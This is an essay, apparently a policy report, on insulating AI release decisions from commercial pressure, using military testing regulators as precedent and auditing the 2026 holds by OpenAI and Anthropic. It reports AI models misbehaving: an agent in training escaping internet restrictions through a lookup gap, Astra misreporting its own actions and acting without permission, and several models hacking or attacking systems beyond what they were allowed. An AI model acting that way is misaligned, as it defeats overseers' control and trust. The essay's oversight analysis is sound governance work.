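In the early 1980s, members of Congress suspected that the armed forces were testing weapons too gently because they wanted to buy them. In 1983 Congress created an independent office at the Pentagon, led by a civilian called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president appoints the director with the Senate's approval, and the director reports directly to the defence secretary instead of to the officials who buy weapons.

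The office approves plans for testing weapons under realistic conditions, with ordinary troops. The manufacturer's staff can take part only if they would also do so in combat. A major weapon can't move from limited to full production until the office's director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. Congress gets that report too, and it receives the office's annual report at the same time as the defence secretary, who can add comments but can't edit it before Congress sees it.

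The director can't stop a purchase, but a negative report can make one hard to justify. In 1985 the defence secretary cancelled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor test results, although the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

The military can get round the rule by stretching limited production. The Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, after its manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000. An AI company could likewise expand a "limited preview" from 20 customers to 20,000 before the formal review ends. A cap on users would prevent that.

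In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said it was doing work that the law didn't require and that others already did, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that they came soon after the office decided to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile-defence system. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and Hegseth was cutting other Pentagon offices too.

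Congress was still legally entitled to the director's reports, but half as many people would be checking the tests behind them. A similar office for AI would need a minimum budget and staff written into law, as well as the right to report.

### Nimrod and Britain's military aviation regulator

Defence ministries have no sales targets, but cutting costs can distort their safety decisions too. Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 Nimrod crash, published in 2009, describes how this happened in Britain.

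BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A team at the Ministry of Defence was responsible for the safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence research company that was formerly part of the ministry, served as independent adviser. In 2004 BAE gave the other two the false impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team didn't check the work properly, and QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE's reports.

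The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Both companies had long experience of secret defence work, and QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, but neither fact helped because nobody read the evidence.

Haddon-Cave also blamed pressure inside the ministry. From 2000, the organisation responsible for maintaining military equipment had to cut its costs by a fifth in about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. The review found that financial targets had distracted officials from safety. These officials would have gained nothing personally from neglecting the Nimrod, but they had budgets to meet, and nobody with enough authority was responsible only for the aircraft's safety.

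In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and inspects the units that fly and maintain them. It belongs to the ministry but is separate from the people who buy and operate aircraft. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also investigates accidents. The new rules made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. A duty holder who can't justify that risk has to stop the flying.

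It is hard to tell how much safer this has made military flying, because fatal accidents are rare and the armed forces' missions have changed a lot since 2010. The regulator's staff also include serving officers who may later return to the units they inspect. But the design is better than the American AI framework in one respect, because the people who want to use the equipment don't certify it.

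### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some of what security reviewers know should stay secret. A list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and a report on what a foreign intelligence service can do might expose a source. Developers shouldn't see all the test questions either. Most other information about a review is much less sensitive.

| Information | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Test questions, unrepaired flaws and intelligence sources | Reviewers with security clearance, and the developer where it needs to make repairs |
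| The kinds of ability that trigger a review | Everyone |
| The criteria for choosing trusted partners | Everyone |
| The start, length and result of each review | Congress immediately, and the public once the review ends |
| The reasons for a restriction | The developer and Congress in full, and the public in summary |

De Mooy points out that American export rules have long used published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. An AI threshold could work the same way, with a law requiring a review of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that California already uses. The number of calculations is easy to predict before training ends, but De Mooy warns that developers can structure training to stay below the threshold, or greatly improve a model afterwards with little extra computing power.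 The government would therefore need a second trigger based on what a model can do.

She also wants a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The thalidomide case is a warning against approval by default. But under a voluntary scheme the government has no right to keep a company waiting indefinitely, and it can still use export controls in an emergency. If Congress made the review compulsory, it would be safer to keep the model on hold until officials decided, allow them one extension at most, and require them to report to Congress whenever they used it.

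The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. The government pays for these centres and restricts their outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. However, MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory do much of their work for the Pentagon, which might make them reluctant to contradict it. QinetiQ's failure also shows that a cleared adviser can do the job badly. At least one reviewer should come from outside the defence budget, and each reviewer should have to sign a statement listing the evidence they have read.

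Allied governments could provide another check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and its funding doesn't depend on the Pentagon. According to Conner, it isn't clear whether the American framework lets companies share models with other governments this way. If it doesn't, the White House should change it, because British testers already handle secrets and would have less to fear from contradicting an American official.

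Congress should get reports directly from the reviewers, as it does from the Pentagon's test office. The reports should count every model that officials reviewed, held back or reserved for the government and its partners. Publishing only the number of approvals would have the same weakness as the figures on software flaws. De Mooy suggests that if the reports stop, the agencies' authority should eventually lapse unless Congress renews it.

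With these safeguards, an intelligence agency could usefully inform a release decision by estimating how much a model would help an attacker. It shouldn't also decide who may use the model, because it will usually want to use it itself.

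## Checking whether the insulation works

Reviewers who give in to commercial pressure and reviewers who resist it make different decisions only when the safety evidence is bad and the launch is valuable. A director, regulator or journalist who wants to test an arrangement should therefore start with the releases that someone refused or delayed, and ask who decided, on what evidence and at what cost.

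Anyone checking the insulation should also ask whether people independent of management took part in the decision. A chief executive who holds back a model is being cautious, but could just as easily have released it, so the decision to hold it back is evidence of insulation only if people outside management insisted on it.

### The holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or paused training at least six times in 2026:

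| Hold | Who decided, as far as the public knows | Evidence | Cost | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos, from April | Anthropic's management | The model's hacking ability | Sales to the general public | None named |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | OpenAI's management | The Hugging Face break-in and early tests of Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | METR and Redwood Research examined the break-in afterwards |
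| Anthropic's summer training pause | Anthropic's management | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks | METR agreed to review the incidents afterwards |
| OpenAI's September training pause | OpenAI's management | An agent that got round its internet restrictions | Not disclosed | None named |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's management | Internal safety tests | A launch planned for October | None named |
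| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic's chief executive | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks | None named |

OpenAI gave the fullest reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. It also started tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when that might have been unsafe. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised these concerns, which evidently reached someone who could act on them.

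The hold came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and that OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon. OpenAI probably lost much less than it would have by holding back a model with no substitute.

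Paul Christiano had joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee 19 days earlier, but nothing public shows whether he or the committee influenced the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the hold but wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

The summer pause was more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research but gives no figure. OpenAI reported on 1 September that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

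In September, OpenAI stopped work because a safety case had failed. The safety case had assumed that an agent in training couldn't reach the live internet, but on 20 September the agent found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses. It used the gap to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France and, after getting an answer, sent 18 more questions. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This is a good use of a safety case, since the justification for continuing had depended on the false assumption.

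The incident also showed that a rule didn't work. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the alert was top priority, but an escape onto the internet seems to qualify. Anyone can compare a published rule with a published incident in this way, without access to the company.

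The September pause also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Public alarm may have influenced the decision as much as the safety case did.

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos cost it less after June, when it began selling the public version, Fable 5. It paused some AI training that summer after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies were by then competing to look more attentive to safety. She quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

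The November delay has some substance. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the delays costly, but WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced them. For a company worth around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of well over $150 billion. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors clearly didn't punish the delay, so it can't show whether a company would accept a delay that investors strongly opposed.

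### Reading a short record of refusals

Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's committee, testified in May 2026 about two delays, the only holds that an independent body is known to have requested. Six months earlier, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's request for his view of its safety work, Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reports. The lack of comment is weak evidence of whether the committee is strict or idle, since a committee that keeps its proceedings confidential would disclose little in either case.

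Even a complete record may prove little. Suppose that a committee has reviewed 20 releases and blocked none. If it ought to block one release in ten, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

So a perfectly good committee would look this lenient about one time in eight. To find the highest refusal rate that fits the record, look for the rate *p* at which 20 approvals in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

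(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 14%.

No refusals in 20 decisions is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 14%. A committee that refuses one release in ten on average would have to make 29 decisions before the chance of seeing no refusals fell below 5%. A frontier developer might need several years to make that many major releases.

A few refusals don't show whether the insulation works either. Two refusals in 20 reviews would be compatible with a true refusal rate from about 1% to 32%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many releases its committee has reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate even such a wide range for Kolter's two delays.

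A low refusal rate can also be a good sign. Engineers who expect a strict review will fix a model before they submit it, and managers may withdraw a weak one before the committee votes. A useful record would therefore also count withdrawals, requests for more evidence and conditional approvals.

The best test of insulation is whether reviewers are as strict with valuable releases as with minor ones. Suppose they hold three of ten minor releases and none of ten major ones. If the three holds had fallen at random among the 20 releases, all of them would have landed on minor ones about 11% of the time. This pattern is therefore a good reason to read the files on the major releases, but not enough evidence to justify an accusation.

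Directors can run a drill instead of waiting for refusals to accumulate. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives and banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. A board could similarly take the safety file for an old model, insert a serious flaw and see whether the reviewers find it. This would test their competence and attention, though it couldn't fully reproduce the pressure of a real launch.

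Companies could make the record much easier to read. A committee at Meta's Oversight Board tracks how the company responds to its recommendations and publishes an assessment, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. OpenAI's committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions. Confidentiality may justify withholding the details of a case, but it hardly justifies withholding these totals.

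### Signs of pressure around a launch

It is easy to check whether a company changed its rules shortly before a launch, since both dates are usually public. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The change may have been realistic, because few companies can stop a determined insider, but it loosened the standard just when Anthropic needed to meet it.

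Shortened tests are another sign. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. MindStudio, a software company, writes on its blog that Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra. Because automated tests run much faster than they used to, asking what testers had to leave out is more useful than counting the days.

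Corrections after a launch can show that the evidence wasn't ready. In a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI clarified how this test related to the model's training and expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Logging such changes publicly is good practice, but OpenAI had already used the results to justify the release. A director should ask whether the people who approved it knew about these limits.

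Outside results that contradict the company's also deserve an explanation. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests.

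Overrides rarely become public, so directors have to ask for the paperwork rather than accept an oral summary. In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey reports that in 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the company's joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

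Late reports deprive reviewers, regulators and other companies of warnings. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI took five days to report its September escape.

Departures of safety staff get the most attention and are the hardest sign to interpret. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. Such statements are better evidence than the departures, because people also leave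 for ordinary reasons. If 15% of a company's employees leave in a normal year, a safety team of 20 will lose five or more people in about one year in six by chance. It helps to compare the team's losses with those of other teams and to check whether the company refills the posts.

### Protected reporting by staff

Employees often know about a shortened test or an ignored objection long before outsiders do, but they may have a lot to lose by reporting it. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

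Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

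Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in a report. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year.

An engineer who trains models, or a contractor who tests them, may not count as a covered employee under the act. The act does not protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper. A complaint about a rushed test may not qualify unless the test concerned a catastrophic risk or the company had promised to do it properly.

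Directors can check how often staff use the reporting channel. In a company with thousands of employees, a year without reports probably means that people don't trust it. An anonymous survey, like the one Boeing gave its certifying engineers in 2016, would be a cheap way to find out whether they do.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives outsiders a legal standard for checking what developers do. An early dispute over this duty concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for such a model. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these safeguards are meant to stop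 a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

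OpenAI may have always intended its reading of the rule, but it published that reading in the safety report released with the model. A company that finds its own rule unclear can ask its board committee to interpret it before the launch and record the answer, so that the people who want to launch don't also decide what the rule means.

OpenAI has since published a separate framework for its legal duties. It describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as also covering practices that go beyond what the law requires. Having two frameworks may clarify the legal duties, but it could make the voluntary promises harder to enforce.

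The penalties are small in any case. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while a six-week hold would cost about $0.8 billion, according to the earlier break-even calculation. A company that obeys the law will probably do so more to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

### A checklist applied to OpenAI

OpenAI is useful to check because it has a committee that can stop releases and has published a good deal about its holds. Its directors could fill most of the gaps in the last column by asking for minutes and staff records, and California's attorney general could ask for many of the same documents. The public learned of the committee's two delays only because Elon Musk sued the company.

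| Question | Public record to December 2026 | What outsiders can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Can an independent body stop a release? | Yes, the Safety and Security Committee | The terms of the contract behind its approval right |
| Has it used that power? | It had formally requested two delays by May 2026 | Which models it delayed, and why |
| How often does it object? | No figures | How many releases it has reviewed |
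| Did it act in the holds of 2026? | OpenAI has credited only its own management | Whether the committee asked for the holds, approved them or only heard about them |
| Would it stop a launch the company badly needed? | No known case | What the delayed launches were worth |
| Has leadership overridden its safety advisers? | No known case | Whether any overrides happened |
| Have rules changed close to a launch? | Yes. OpenAI announced a rewrite while Astra was waiting, and published a disputed reading with GPT-5.3-Codex | Who asked for the changes |
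| Do testers have enough time? | Apollo reportedly had about three days with Astra | How long internal testers had, and what they left out |
| Do staff follow the rules for stopping a run? | Doubtful. They took about two and a half hours in September | How often alerts go unanswered |
| Does the company report incidents promptly? | Sometimes. It took five days in September, but disclosed summer incidents on government websites only that month | Incidents it hasn't disclosed |
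| Does it keep its safety staff? | It fired three safety researchers and reportedly closed its preparedness team | Turnover in each team, and the reasons |
| Do staff trust the reporting channel? | No figures | How many reports they made, and what happened next |
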